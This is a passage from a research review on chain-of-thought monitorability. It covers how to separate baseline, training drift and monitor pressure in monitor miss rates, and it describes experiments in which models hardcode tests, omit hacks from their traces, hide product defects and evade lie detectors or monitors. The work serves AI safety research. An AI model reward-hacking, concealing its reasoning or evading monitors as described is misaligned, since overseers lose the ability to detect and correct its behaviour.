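H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If four options are equally likely after someone reads the trace, the entropy is 2 bits, and if only one remains possible, it is 0. Jia and colleagues estimate entropy with a separate language model that reads the trace and predicts the answer.

Completeness means that, for someone who already has the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer:

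I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

I is mutual information, which here is how much knowing the prompt would reduce the remaining uncertainty. Necessity means that changing the trace would change the answer. Testing for it requires intervening on the trace or estimating what an intervention would do, so the finished text alone is not enough.

To estimate completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues block the model's access to either the prompt or the trace while it produces the answer. They then use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written D, to measure how far the answer probabilities move:

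KL-DE = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

A large KL-DE indicates a shortcut from the prompt to the answer, and a large KL-Nec indicates reliance on the trace. An alternative pair of measures uses gradients, which show how much a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the answer. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total gradient, and Grad-Nec is the trace's share.

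The validation compared two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, on graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four leading language models judged that Qwen acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen as more faithful. KL-Nec ranked the two models in the wrong order, and the difference was statistically significant, so a significant KL-Nec result can favor the less faithful model.

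This is a weak test of the measures that passed. There were only two models to rank, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. The measures were compared against verdicts on whether a model had acknowledged a hint, the kind of judgement that Young's classifiers disagreed about. The gradient measures also add up contributions over tokens, so a longer trace might score higher on necessity just because it is longer.

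KL-DE is also unreliable when a model is almost certain of its answer. In a model trained to repair code, KL-DE fluctuated with the model's certainty, while Grad-DE changed smoothly. Reinforcement learning often makes models more certain, so a change in KL-DE after training may mostly reflect that increased certainty rather than shortcuts.

Completeness also differs from disclosure. In the silent hardcoding example, a reader who saw only the trace would expect a different program, so the trace correctly counts as incomplete. But suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to build a historical argument for option D and conclude with D. The trace is then enough to predict the answer, and the prompt adds almost nothing, so the trace counts as complete even though it never mentions the professor. Completeness can therefore supplement a hint test but can't replace it.

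### When the judge errs differently in each arm

Most experiments on monitor pressure still rely on a judge, so it matters how the judge's mistakes affect a comparison. Let s be the share of real acknowledgements that the judge recognises and t the share of silent traces that it correctly classes as silent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship:

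observed rate = s × true rate + (1 − t) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose s is 0.9 and t is 0.8, and that a control arm trained without the monitor truly acknowledges 70% of hints, while an arm trained with the monitor acknowledges 40%. The judge would put these rates at 69% and 48%. The true difference of 30 points is measured as 21, because equal errors in both arms multiply any difference by s + t − 1, which is 0.7 here. The measured effect is smaller than the true effect but has the same direction, and the errors don't create an effect where none exists. With the judge that Zaman and Srivastava used, the factor would be about 0.2, so a 30-point effect would be measured as about six points.

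Now suppose that monitor training leaves the true rate at 70% but makes the admissions vaguer. "The professor says D, so I'll go with D" becomes "D fits the available indications". If the judge recognises only 60% of these admissions, it reports 0.6 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, which is again 48%. The drop from 69% to 48% could therefore mean that the model stopped admitting the influence of many hints, or that it kept admitting it in words the judge didn't recognise. Vaguer wording would still be a real effect of the pressure, and it would harm a monitor with the same weakness. But a better judge could detect the vague admissions, which it could not do if they were missing.

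*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and t from a sample with human labels and then solving for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1)

When the judge is weak, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in s or t produce large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing one labelled sample for several models assumes the judge makes the same errors on all of them. Monitor pressure may break that assumption by changing how traces are worded, so human annotators need to label a sample from each arm without knowing which arm each trace came from.

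## Why can a monitor's misses not simply be blamed on training pressure?

Accurate labels in both arms show how many hacks a monitor missed, but not why. Some of the misses may predate the training, and others may come from parts of the training unrelated to the monitor. A penalty can also change which hacks the model still attempts, which can raise the share the monitor misses even if no trace has become less open.

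### Three parts of one miss rate

The miss rate is the share of actual misbehaviour that the monitor fails to flag:

miss rate = P(not flagged | misbehaviour)

The vertical bar means "given", so the rate ignores every run in which the model behaved well. Researchers need a way to find the misbehaviour that does not depend on the monitor, such as hidden tests in a programming task. They can then measure the rate three times, with the same tasks, monitor and threshold for flagging: on the model before training, on a control arm that had the training without the monitor, and on the arm that had the training with it. The final rate splits into three parts:

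m(monitored) = m(start) + [m(control) − m(start)] + [m(monitored) − m(control)]

Suppose the monitor misses 30% of hacks before training, and after training it misses 45% in the control arm and 70% in the monitored arm. Of that 70%, 30 points were there before training, 15 came from ordinary training drift, and 25 came from the monitor's pressure on training. Someone who only compared the monitored model before and after training would attribute 40 points to that pressure, and someone who saw only the final model might attribute all 70 to it.

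A model's reasoning can become harder to monitor even when training doesn't reward hiding. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), monitorability fell after models learned to write their mathematical reasoning in a persona's style, although the training contained no examples of concealment.

The result also depends on which monitors the control arm leaves out. A monitor that sees only the output can still change the trace, because habits learned for outputs can spill over into traces. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* adds that a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces the trace. If the control arm keeps an output monitor, the comparison measures only the extra effect of monitoring the trace. Measuring the effect of all the monitoring requires a control arm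 with neither monitor.

The split applies to rates, not individual traces. The monitor misses 70 of every 100 hacks in the monitored arm, but nobody can tell which 25 of those it would have caught without training pressure. Some of the 25-point increase may not come from hiding, because the miss rate also depends on which hacks remain after training.

### A higher miss rate with nothing newly hidden

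Suppose a control arm produces 100 hacks in 1,000 runs. The traces openly describe 60 of the hacks and omit the other 40. If the monitor catches every hack the traces describe and none of the others, its miss rate is 40%.

Suppose a penalty for flagged traces leads the model to do the task honestly in 50 of the runs where it would have hacked openly, and changes no other trace. Ten open hacks and 40 silent ones remain. The miss rate has doubled from 40% to 80%, but the 40 silent hacks are the same as before.

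If the penalty instead makes the model stop mentioning those 50 hacks while still committing them, the monitor misses 90 hacks out of 100. Judged by the miss rate alone, this looks only slightly worse than the previous case.

| Case | Open hacks | Silent hacks | Miss rate | Undetected misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor in training | 60 | 40 | 40% | 4% |
| Penalty removes 50 open hacks | 10 | 40 | 80% | 4% |
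| Penalty silences 50 open hacks | 10 | 90 | 90% | 9% |

The last column is the share of all runs that contain misbehaviour the monitor does not flag:

undetected misbehaviour rate = share of runs with misbehaviour × miss rate

Researchers should report the undetected rate together with the miss rate, so that readers can also divide the first by the second to find how often the model misbehaves. In the second row, that is 4% ÷ 80%, or 5% of runs.

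The customer-support experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows how the miss rate alone can mislead. Their monitor caught none of the original model's false denials of product defects, but it caught 39.5% of them after the model had trained on documents about concealment and monitoring. The original model had the worse miss rate, but it denied a defect in only 0.7% of the runs that contained one, at most six denials in the whole test, while the trained model did so in 55.6%. Multiplying each model's denial rate by its miss rate gives undetected denials in 0.7% of those runs for the original model and about 34% for the trained one.

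Further training designed to make the traces more informative then reduced denials to 24.5% and the monitor's miss rate to 6.9%. Although the monitor now caught nearly all denials, about 1.7% of runs with a defect still contained an undetected one, more than twice the original figure.

Even the two rates together leave some ambiguity. The second row of the table could also arise if the penalty silenced 40 open hacks, removed the other ten missing open hacks, and happened to remove all 40 hacks that were already silent. The totals would be the same, but every remaining silent hack would be newly hidden. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to compare the arms task by task and check whether the tasks with silent hacks under the penalty also had silent hacks in the control arm.

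A recent experiment may contain a selection effect of this kind. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They did not supervise its traces during reinforcement learning, but they had earlier trained it on example traces filtered for consistency with the constitution. They then rewarded both this model and the original gpt-oss-20b for hacking in programming environments, and evaluated them on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a hack could pass. Three Claude models served as monitors, each with its threshold set to flag 2% of honest runs. On tasks adapted from real software repositories, all three caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained model's hacks than of the original model's.

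Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the monitors missed hacks because the model was hacking on different tasks, where hacks are harder to spot, rather than because it had learned to conceal them. On a second set of shorter programming problems, the monitors caught most hacks by both models, except for the weakest monitor when it could not see the reasoning. The difference in tasks is a plausible explanation, but the example traces could also have taught the model to write less openly about breaking its rules, and a judge's rewards for answers that followed the constitution could have affected its traces.

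Neither rate can be measured without a separate check on behaviour. Zhou and Tao penalised models for settling on their final answer early in the trace, since hardcoded answers tend to appear early. In all six runs with such a penalty, the median penalty score ended at zero, but the share of attempts that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9% to 94%. Under one version of the penalty, three runs that differed only in their random seed ended at 16%, 88% and 94%. A developer who watched only the penalty score could not have told these runs apart.

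### Little room to show an effect

Pressure can only remove admissions that a model would otherwise make, which creates a ceiling problem. If the control arm's miss rate is already 90%, the monitored arm's miss rate can be at most ten points higher, however strong the pressure.

Suppose training pressure stops a model from admitting half of the hacks it would otherwise admit. A miss rate of 30% would rise to 65%, but a miss rate of 90% would rise only to 95%. By a standard sample-size formula, an experiment would need about 30 hacks in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the first change, and about 430 to have the same chance of detecting the second. These figures leave out variation between training runs, which Zhou and Tao's results suggest can be very large.

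Some baseline miss rates in earlier experiments are already close to this ceiling. Duzan and Stickland's monitor detected the influence of a passing remark in 16% of everyday choices, and Yan and Hewitt's flagged 18% of hacks. Even if training pressure caused the monitors to miss all of these cases too, their miss rates would rise by only 16 and 18 points.

Researchers can partly correct for the ceiling by dividing the increase by the room that was available:

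share of detections lost = [m(monitored) − m(control)] ÷ [1 − m(control)]

With the earlier figures of 45% and 70%, the monitor loses 25 of a possible 55 percentage points, or about 45% of its detections. In the example where pressure suppresses half of the admissions, the result is 50% at either baseline. But the fraction becomes very noisy when the control arm contains almost no admissions, because it then depends on a few traces. The selection problem also remains, since a penalty that removes open hacks would still count as a loss of detections.

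A clean experiment therefore needs a task on which the model normally writes about its misbehaviour. This makes the effect easier to see but limits how far the result applies to other tasks. A model may announce a simple hack out of habit, without needing to write about it to carry it out. Korbak and colleagues warn that common tests of faithfulness do not separate this tendency to reason aloud from a need to do so. Pressure might easily remove an admission that the model did not need. If the model could not work out the hack without writing it down, it would have to respond to the same pressure by giving up the hack, finding a less obvious way to write it, or learning to do more of the reasoning internally.

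The persona experiment is consistent with this distinction. Its training reduced the models' spontaneous disclosures, while side tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained more monitorable. An experiment that relies on admissions a model can easily drop may therefore exaggerate how fragile monitoring is on harder tasks. It also can't establish how much effect training pressure would have where the model was already silent, though a developer would still have a monitoring problem there.

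### Real obfuscation mistaken for baseline

The opposite mistake is to dismiss an effect of pressure because models always leave things out of their reasoning. A developer might accept a final miss rate of 70% because another model has a similar rate, even though the right control arm would have had a rate of 45%.

A before-and-after comparison can also mislead when ordinary drift would have lowered the miss rate. Suppose a model starts with a miss rate of 30%, and training without a monitor would have reduced this to 10%, perhaps by encouraging more explicit explanations. With the monitor, the rate stays at 30%. The comparison shows no change, but the pressure has made the rate 20 points higher than it would have been.

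Small samples can also hide an effect of training pressure. If each arm contains 100 hacks and the monitor misses 45% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −14 to +14 points. An experiment of that size could easily overlook a ten-point effect, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the pressure had no effect.

An average monitorability score can also remain steady while a model stops mentioning something rare. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a hypothetical model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the traces a grader reads. If the grader gave lower rewards only to those traces, the model could learn to omit the goals while its overall score stayed the same. Redwood Research considers such a case plausible but unlikely, and thinks a monitor would probably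 still catch the model's harmful actions. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model had those goals. Detecting that loss would require a measure aimed at the rare statements, and far more traces than an ordinary monitorability test uses.

### Does the cause matter if the monitor misses either way?

One could object that the cause of a miss doesn't matter. If an agent sabotages a program and the monitor misses it, the damage is the same whether the model learned to hide its plan or never had a habit of writing it down. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs to know how much misbehaviour the monitor will miss, which a breakdown of causes does not change.

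The objection is largely right for that decision, although the relevant figure is the undetected misbehaviour rate, not the miss rate. But the developer's choice of remedy depends on the cause. With the invented figures, retraining the model without the penalty should lower the miss rate from 70% to about 45%. The 30 points that were there before training and the 15 that the rest of the training added would remain. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers might go back to an earlier version of the model to address losses that appear during training. Omissions that were there at the start need a different remedy, such as a monitor that also reads actions or activations.

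Dropping the penalty may achieve less if the model has already stopped mentioning its hacks in its reasoning. If every attempt at a task is an unmentioned hack, all of them earn the same reward, so training does not teach the model to mention hacks again. Starting a new run from an earlier version of the model would avoid this.

The reply would be weaker if a single remedy worked whatever the cause, and Anwar and colleagues offer a candidate. For each prompt, their method samples several traces and outputs from the model, and gives each trace a reward:

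reward = [log p(output | prompt, own trace) − log (average p(output | prompt, each sampled trace))] ÷ output length

The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the other traces for the same prompt. Training focuses on the least informative traces. A separate constraint discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given trace, partly to prevent it from inventing a private code. Training doesn't involve a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

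The method recovered much of the monitorability that models had lost through monitor pressure, training for brevity or documents about monitoring. It also improved the monitorability of a model that nobody had deliberately degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors predicted from partial traces whether that model's responses would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points.

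This is good evidence that developers can sometimes repair a trace without knowing what damaged it. But the method rewards information about the output rather than its causes, so it can favour a trace that never mentions what swayed the answer, as Jia and colleagues' completeness measure can. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains extend to monitoring failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. And the main practical reason to separate the causes is to learn which part of the training to change in the next model, which a repair does not reveal.

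### The dispute over training against monitors

The same distinction affects a wider argument about whether developers should ever use a monitor's verdicts as a training signal. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues most firmly against this. It says developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or the technique they use to inspect that method, because training on either teaches the model to defeat the inspection where they most need it. *CoT Monitoring*, the OpenAI paper by Baker and colleagues, is more qualified, recommending that because it is hard to tell when traces have become obfuscated, developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", forgoing the gains from strong direct pressure on traces.

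*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training against monitors. All alignment training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, such as a judge's opinion of the output, and monitors may make it easier to specify things that an output does not reveal. The post also recounts Josh Levy's objection to Baker and colleagues' experiment. Their monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could satisfy it by saying less in its reasoning. A monitor with access to both might have made honest work the easier option. Korbak and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that traces may be fragile under direct supervision but that a rule protecting them unconditionally could rule out training that makes models substantially safer.

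The invented hacks show why a rising miss rate isn't enough to settle this. When the penalty removed 50 open hacks, the miss rate doubled, but the model hacked half as often and the number of hacks that escaped notice didn't rise. A supporter could reasonably call that a success. When the penalty instead made the model stop revealing those 50 hacks in its reasoning, the number that escaped notice more than doubled, which is what opponents fear. An opponent could still object to the first outcome, because the developer now sees ten open hacks instead of 60 and so has much less evidence of the model's remaining tendency to hack.

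Opponents of training against monitors also argue that, regardless of the miss rate, a clean result from a monitor is no longer good evidence that a model is safe once the developer has trained on that monitor. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* illustrates this with an example by Matt MacDermott. Suppose only ten of every 100 candidate models are aligned, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, nine aligned and nine misaligned models remain, so each remaining model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains all 100 models to pass, and they learn to do so without becoming any more aligned, the chance stays at 10%.

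The second half of the example assumes the worst about training, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that assumption. Some evidence suggests that the outcome depends on the detector. The same post describes an experiment with lie detectors that read a model's activations. When the detectors caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the model learned to evade them and lied more than 85% of the time. It lied less than 25% of the time with detectors that caught more than about 80%, with a strong penalty for departing from the original honest model, or with a different training method. These results are encouraging for some uses of detectors in training, but the experiment did not test detectors that read traces.

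Both sides think it is very important to keep some check that training has not touched. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* would allow training on activation detectors if other measures, whose failures are not closely related, remain available for testing, but it considers trace monitors a worse choice for training. Developers can train fresh activation detectors on different data or layers, but if pressure moves the incriminating reasoning out of the trace altogether, no other trace monitor will find it. People can also read traces directly, so damaging them deprives human reviewers of evidence they do not get from activations.

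Redwood Research cautions that a ban on grading traces would still leave two ways for training to affect monitorability. Pressure on outputs can spill over into traces, and a model trained on an earlier model's text may learn to omit the same kinds of information. Either could affect monitorability more than a small amount of direct training on traces.

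## Does reinforcement learning change reasoning traces when no monitor is in the reward?

The example that split the miss rate assumed that a monitor would miss more hacks after ordinary training. Experiments on real models have found such drift, and sometimes drift in the opposite direction.

### Why a reward for the answer can change the trace

Even when the reward depends only on the answer, an admission can affect it indirectly, because it influences what the model does next.

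Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program and earns a reward of 1 if the result passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise. In four attempts, the model submits a table of the expected outputs without mentioning hardcoding in its trace, and passes. In the other four, the trace begins with "I could just return the expected outputs". The model does this in two of them and passes. In the other two it reconsiders, tries a real repair and fails. The average reward is 0.75, so each attempt that doesn't mention hardcoding has an advantage of +0.25. The four that mention it have an average advantage of −0.25, because two are at +0.25 and two at −0.75. Training therefore makes the model mention hardcoding less often, even though the reward doesn't depend on the trace.

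The effect reverses if writing the hack down helps the model carry it out. If all four attempts that drafted the table in the trace passed, and two of the attempts that didn't failed because of copying mistakes, then by the same arithmetic training would make the model more likely to write the hack down.

Anwar and colleagues see this as a transfer problem. Training shapes the trace for one task, producing a well-rewarded output, and a monitor then uses it for another, predicting some property of that output. The monitor succeeds if training for the first task happens to preserve the information needed for the second.

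A model may also come to depend less on its trace. If using a cue in the prompt reliably earns reward, training can strengthen the model's tendency to answer directly from the prompt, until its reasoning has little effect on the answer.

### A professor who is right three times out of four

Jia and colleagues trained the smallest of three models from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a Stanford professor's guess at the answer, which was correct 75% of the time. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and the reward did not depend on the trace.

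A model that always copies the professor's guess is right about 75% of the time without doing any arithmetic. Under standard training, accuracy levelled off near that rate, and the model copied a sharply increasing share of the wrong guesses. The share of traces containing the guessed number stayed low and unstable. This measure can overstate openness, because a correct solution will contain the number whenever the professor is right, even if the trace never mentions the professor. The low share therefore suggests that in many traces the model neither worked out the answer nor revealed where it came from.

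To find out which route the answer depended on, the experimenters changed the guessed number either in the prompt or in the trace. They flipped its sign, doubled it or replaced it with a random number, and measured how far the answer probabilities moved:

score = (shift from changing the trace − shift from changing the prompt) ÷ (sum of the two shifts)

The score runs from −1, when only the number in the prompt affected the answer, to +1, when only the number in the trace did. With standard training, it became increasingly negative for all three changes. The model had learned to take the answer from the prompt, so the low rate of mentions wasn't only due to how the trace was worded.

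### Lookup tables that the trace leaves out

The second task was closer to the hardcoded prime function. Jia and colleagues gave two larger Gemma models faulty programs and some of the tests that a repaired version should pass. The reward depended only on these visible tests, so a model could earn it by submitting a lookup table, a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output.

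For the smaller model, the share of programs passing the visible tests soon approached 100%, while the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Lookup tables became more common as this gap opened, but they almost never appeared in the traces. In one published example, the trace covered only edge cases that the faulty program failed to handle, but the submitted program hardcoded all eight visible tests. The larger model behaved similarly.

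This result came from a pattern search for lookup code in the trace, and a language-model judge produced a similar one. The judge's ratings showed the standard-training model rapidly becoming less open as training continued. The prompt may have contributed to the silence, since the published example included an instruction not to hardcode the test inputs, and admitting to hardcoding would have meant openly breaking it. But the instruction stayed the same throughout training, so it doesn't explain why openness declined.

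According to Young's *Lie to Me*, a 2025 study had already found that models mentioned the hacks they learned in training less than 2% of the time.

Both of these tasks rewarded the shortcut that the traces left out. In a third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on ordinary math problems with no hints and no opportunity to hack. They then added wrong hints to 1,000 held-out problems. As standard training went on, the model disclosed the hint less often when it followed one.

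This is the paper's most direct evidence of ordinary training drift, because the training included no hints for the model to use or conceal. Anyone who had added a trace monitor and compared the model before and after training would have blamed the monitor for at least some of the decline. But the result comes from one fairly small model, which may have followed hints on different questions after training, and that alone could change the disclosure rate.

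### Same reward, different update

Jia and colleagues also trained models with the same reward but changed how the training program turned rewards into updates of the model's parameters. They tried four changes, each meant to make the answer depend more on the trace:

| Method | What it changes during the update | Traces revealing lookup tables |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens cannot draw directly on the prompt | Much more often |
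| Gradient mask | Answer tokens can draw on the prompt, but training does not directly reinforce that connection | Almost never, as with standard training |
| CoT Gradient | Only trace tokens contribute directly to the parameter changes | Much more often, and most consistently |
| FACT | A small disturbance makes the model's internal representation of the prompt less reliable | Much more often, but less consistently |

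The models still hacked with every method. Nearly all programs passed the visible tests, but the hidden pass rate stayed at about 32%. The traces differed between methods, and with CoT Gradient the judge found that almost every trace behind a hack revealed it. A monitor would therefore have had very different miss rates on models that performed about equally well on the tests, even though none was trained against a monitor.

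On the arithmetic task, all four methods made traces more likely to contain the guess. CoT Gradient also improved accuracy when the guess was wrong, so it seems to have reduced copying as well as making it more visible in the traces. In the third experiment, the model trained with CoT Gradient followed wrong hints about as often as the standard model, but about 90% of the traces behind those answers showed some sign of the hint.

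The gradient mask failed on code repair, but it should have helped there too if silent hacks came only from training that reinforced the direct route from prompt to answer. The results do show that the reward alone doesn't determine how open a model becomes. A control arm with the right reward but a different update method from the monitored arm's could therefore behave differently for reasons unrelated to the monitor.

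### A reward for brevity

Developers often want shorter traces because each token costs time and money. Anwar and colleagues measured what this can do to a trace by training GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps on graduate-level science questions, with a reward that favoured shorter reasoning when the answer was correct. A language model then graded the traces from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility, and the experimenters combined the two grades:

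monitorability score = √(coverage × legibility)

A trace with full marks for legibility and a 3 for coverage would score √12, or about 3.46. The average scores fell on all three sets of test questions:

| Questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

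The drop on GPQA-Diamond is about 8% of the original score. Over the same 200 steps, the average trace shrank by two-thirds, from about 71 sentences to 24. The traces lost a much smaller share of what the judge rated as necessary, so much of the removed text was probably repetition or checking.

Another test measured how much the remaining reasoning affected the answer. The experimenters cut each trace at successive points, had the model continue from there, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the trace's final answer by more than ten percentage points. At least one such passage appeared in 41.9% of traces before compression (95% interval 34.8–49.0%) and 37.4% afterwards (30.8–43.9%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

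The scores don't translate directly into a monitor's miss rate, because exam questions give the model little opportunity to misbehave. A trace can also keep every step needed for the answer but lose the one remark that would have alerted a monitor. A brevity reward might remove a remark like "The test only checks one value" early, because the model can hardcode the value without writing it. The comparison is between one model and its earlier versions, so part of the decline may come from the reward for correct answers rather than the preference for short ones.

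### When training makes traces more informative

Drift can also make traces easier to monitor. Earlier work had reported that monitorability sometimes improves early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is correct. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, a 2026 conference paper, tested this across model families and training subjects and found that the improvement depended on the training data. Diverse data and instruction-following tasks were particularly important. Gains in reasoning ability did not imply gains in monitorability, so a developer can't infer from better benchmark results that the traces have become more informative.

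The paper attributes the improvement mainly to the models' responses becoming less random and the models paying more attention to the prompt. It found that stronger dependence of the answer on the trace played a much smaller role. This fits better with Jia and colleagues' results than the headline finding suggests. A more consistent model is easier to predict, and a trace that refers to more of the prompt gives a monitor more information, even if the answer depends no more on the trace than before. A monitor could therefore do better on average while the traces continued to omit a learned shortcut.

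Given these results, a developer can't safely assume a standard correction for drift. For example, they can't subtract the decline in Jia and colleagues' mathematics run from the change in another model, because different data might have produced an increase. They have to measure the amount and even the direction of drift in a control arm with the same data.

### Pretraining, architecture and two proxies

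Pretraining on large amounts of text, which comes before reinforcement learning, also affects how much a model needs to write down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 10 November 2026) examined OpenAI's models at several stages of development. It used two proxies for monitorability, which were how well a model can solve problems without a trace and how often it can change the form or content of its trace when told to, called controllability. A model that solves problems well without a trace could plan misbehaviour without writing it down, and a model with high controllability could disguise what it does write.

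Capability without a trace improved as the perplexity of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each actual token)

A perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining mainly aims to reduce perplexity, so developers can't easily avoid this effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation and urged all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. A correlation between models doesn't show that perplexity is the cause, since newer models usually also differ in size and data.

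Some architectural changes had a similar effect. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before producing each token of the trace. More of the reasoning can then happen between written tokens, which weakens the argument that a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text.

Pachocki and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, a model's ability to control its trace. An earlier OpenAI study, reported in March 2026, seems to conflict with this. It found that models struggled to control their traces and became worse at it with additional training after pretraining. The test asked them, for example, to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the trace. According to The Decoder's *AI models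 can barely control their own reasoning*, scores ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced controllability more than tenfold.

Both findings can be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training a model to follow detailed instructions might teach it to control its writing in general, while long training runs on mathematics might make it settle into one style of reasoning. This is only a possible explanation, but the difference between the findings is another reason not to apply an estimate of drift from one training run to another.

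Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but conclude from the two together that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. The proxies measure what a model is able to leave out or disguise, and a model may still write openly about a hack that it could have hidden. In some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading a monitor, according to Inc. Russia's account of the study. But in the persona experiment described earlier, training in a controlled style of reasoning did reduce monitorability. High proxy scores are therefore a reason to measure the miss rate again, but they can't replace that measurement.

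The four factors affect different parts of the split into baseline, drift and pressure. Pretraining and architecture largely determine the miss rate at the start, and their influence is the same in both arms if the arms begin from the same model. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data act later in training, so they contribute to drift unless the data itself carries the effects of a monitor. An earlier model that learned to withhold reasoning from a trace monitor might pass on that habit through the text it generates. If both arms train on that text, the difference between them measures only the new monitor's effect, and the control arm's drift includes some pressure inherited from the earlier monitor.

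### Is a reward on outputs free of pressure?

Training that rewards only outputs is an uncertain middle case because, as described earlier, its effects can spill over into traces. Whether it exerts monitor pressure depends on what the outputs are rewarded for.

Three versions of the code-repair task illustrate the difference. In the first, the reward depends only on the visible tests, as it did in the work of Jia and colleagues. A model that passes the tests with a lookup table earns the same reward whether or not its reasoning trace admits this, so any change in how often the model admits it is ordinary drift.

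In the second version, the reward also includes hidden tests. A lookup table fails them whether or not the reasoning trace mentions it, so the reward discourages hacking without favouring traces that omit it. The remaining hacks may still be harder to spot, but that would be the selection effect described earlier, which doesn't require concealment.

The third version adds a language model that reads the submitted program and deducts reward if it looks suspicious. A comment such as "hardcoded to pass the tests" would reduce the trained model's reward, while the same program without the comment might not be penalized. Through spillover, the trained model could learn to leave such remarks out of its trace too. If that happens, the output grader creates monitor pressure without ever seeing a trace, because it pushes the model towards traces that a trace monitor will not flag.

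Many real rewards are harder to classify. A person rating answers for helpfulness may prefer a confident explanation to one that admits a shortcut, and a reward model trained on such ratings can reproduce that preference. Instruction-tuned models such as those used by Jia and colleagues may already have been trained this way. The rate at which they admit shortcuts at the start of the experiment may therefore reflect earlier pressure, even if the experiment adds none.

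An arm with output rewards can still be a useful control if researchers state which effect they are measuring. For example, if the miss rate is 45% with the visible tests alone, 55% when a grader also inspects the program, and 70% when a monitor inspects the trace as well, then the trace monitor adds 15 percentage points and the grader and monitor together add 25. Treating the 55% arm as free of pressure would count the output grader's 10 points as ordinary drift.

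### What the control arm has to share

The right control is therefore a copy of the model that is trained without the monitor, not the model before training. The copy needs the same starting point, data, task reward, brevity reward (if there is one), method of updating the parameters and length of training.

Anwar and colleagues' brevity figures show how large the error can be. Suppose a developer adds a trace monitor to their 200 steps of compression and the model ends with a score of 3.40 on GPQA-Diamond. The score before training was 3.794, so the monitor appears to have lowered it by 0.394 points. Compared with a control arm stopped after 100 steps, which scored 3.617, the apparent drop is 0.217 points. The control arm with all 200 steps scored 3.480, so only 0.080 points of the drop can be attributed to the monitor.

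## Which experiments isolate the effect of monitor pressure?

Few published experiments include a control that isolates the effect of monitor pressure. One experiment with such a control tests only what a model learns about being monitored. Another was meant to compare three monitors during training, but one monitor never worked and so became an unplanned control.

### Two copies of a deceptive model

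Haskins, Chughtai and Engels used eight models in the customer-support experiment with documents about monitoring, described earlier. Once a model had learned to hide product defects, they made two copies of it. They trained the behaviour-only copy on more documents about hiding defects, and the monitor-aware copy on the documents about the monitor. Both copies received the same total number of documents, so they differ in the content of their later training but not in their starting point or the amount of training.

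For gpt-oss-120b, the results as shares of all runs were:

| Copy | Detected deception | Undetected deception | All deception | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only | 44.7% | 1.7% | 46.4% | about 4% |
| Monitor-aware | 12.0% | 25.7% | 37.7% | about 68% |

The miss rates are 1.7 ÷ 46.4 and 25.7 ÷ 37.7.

Selection alone can't explain the monitor-aware copy's 68% miss rate. The copy deceived less often, so its miss rate could have risen partly because the documents about monitoring stopped deception that would have been detected, as when a penalty removed open hacks and left the silent ones. But if the documents had only stopped some of the deception, undetected deception would have stayed at 1.7% of runs or fallen. A 68% miss rate would then have required detected deception to drop to 0.8% of runs or less, and it was 12.0%.

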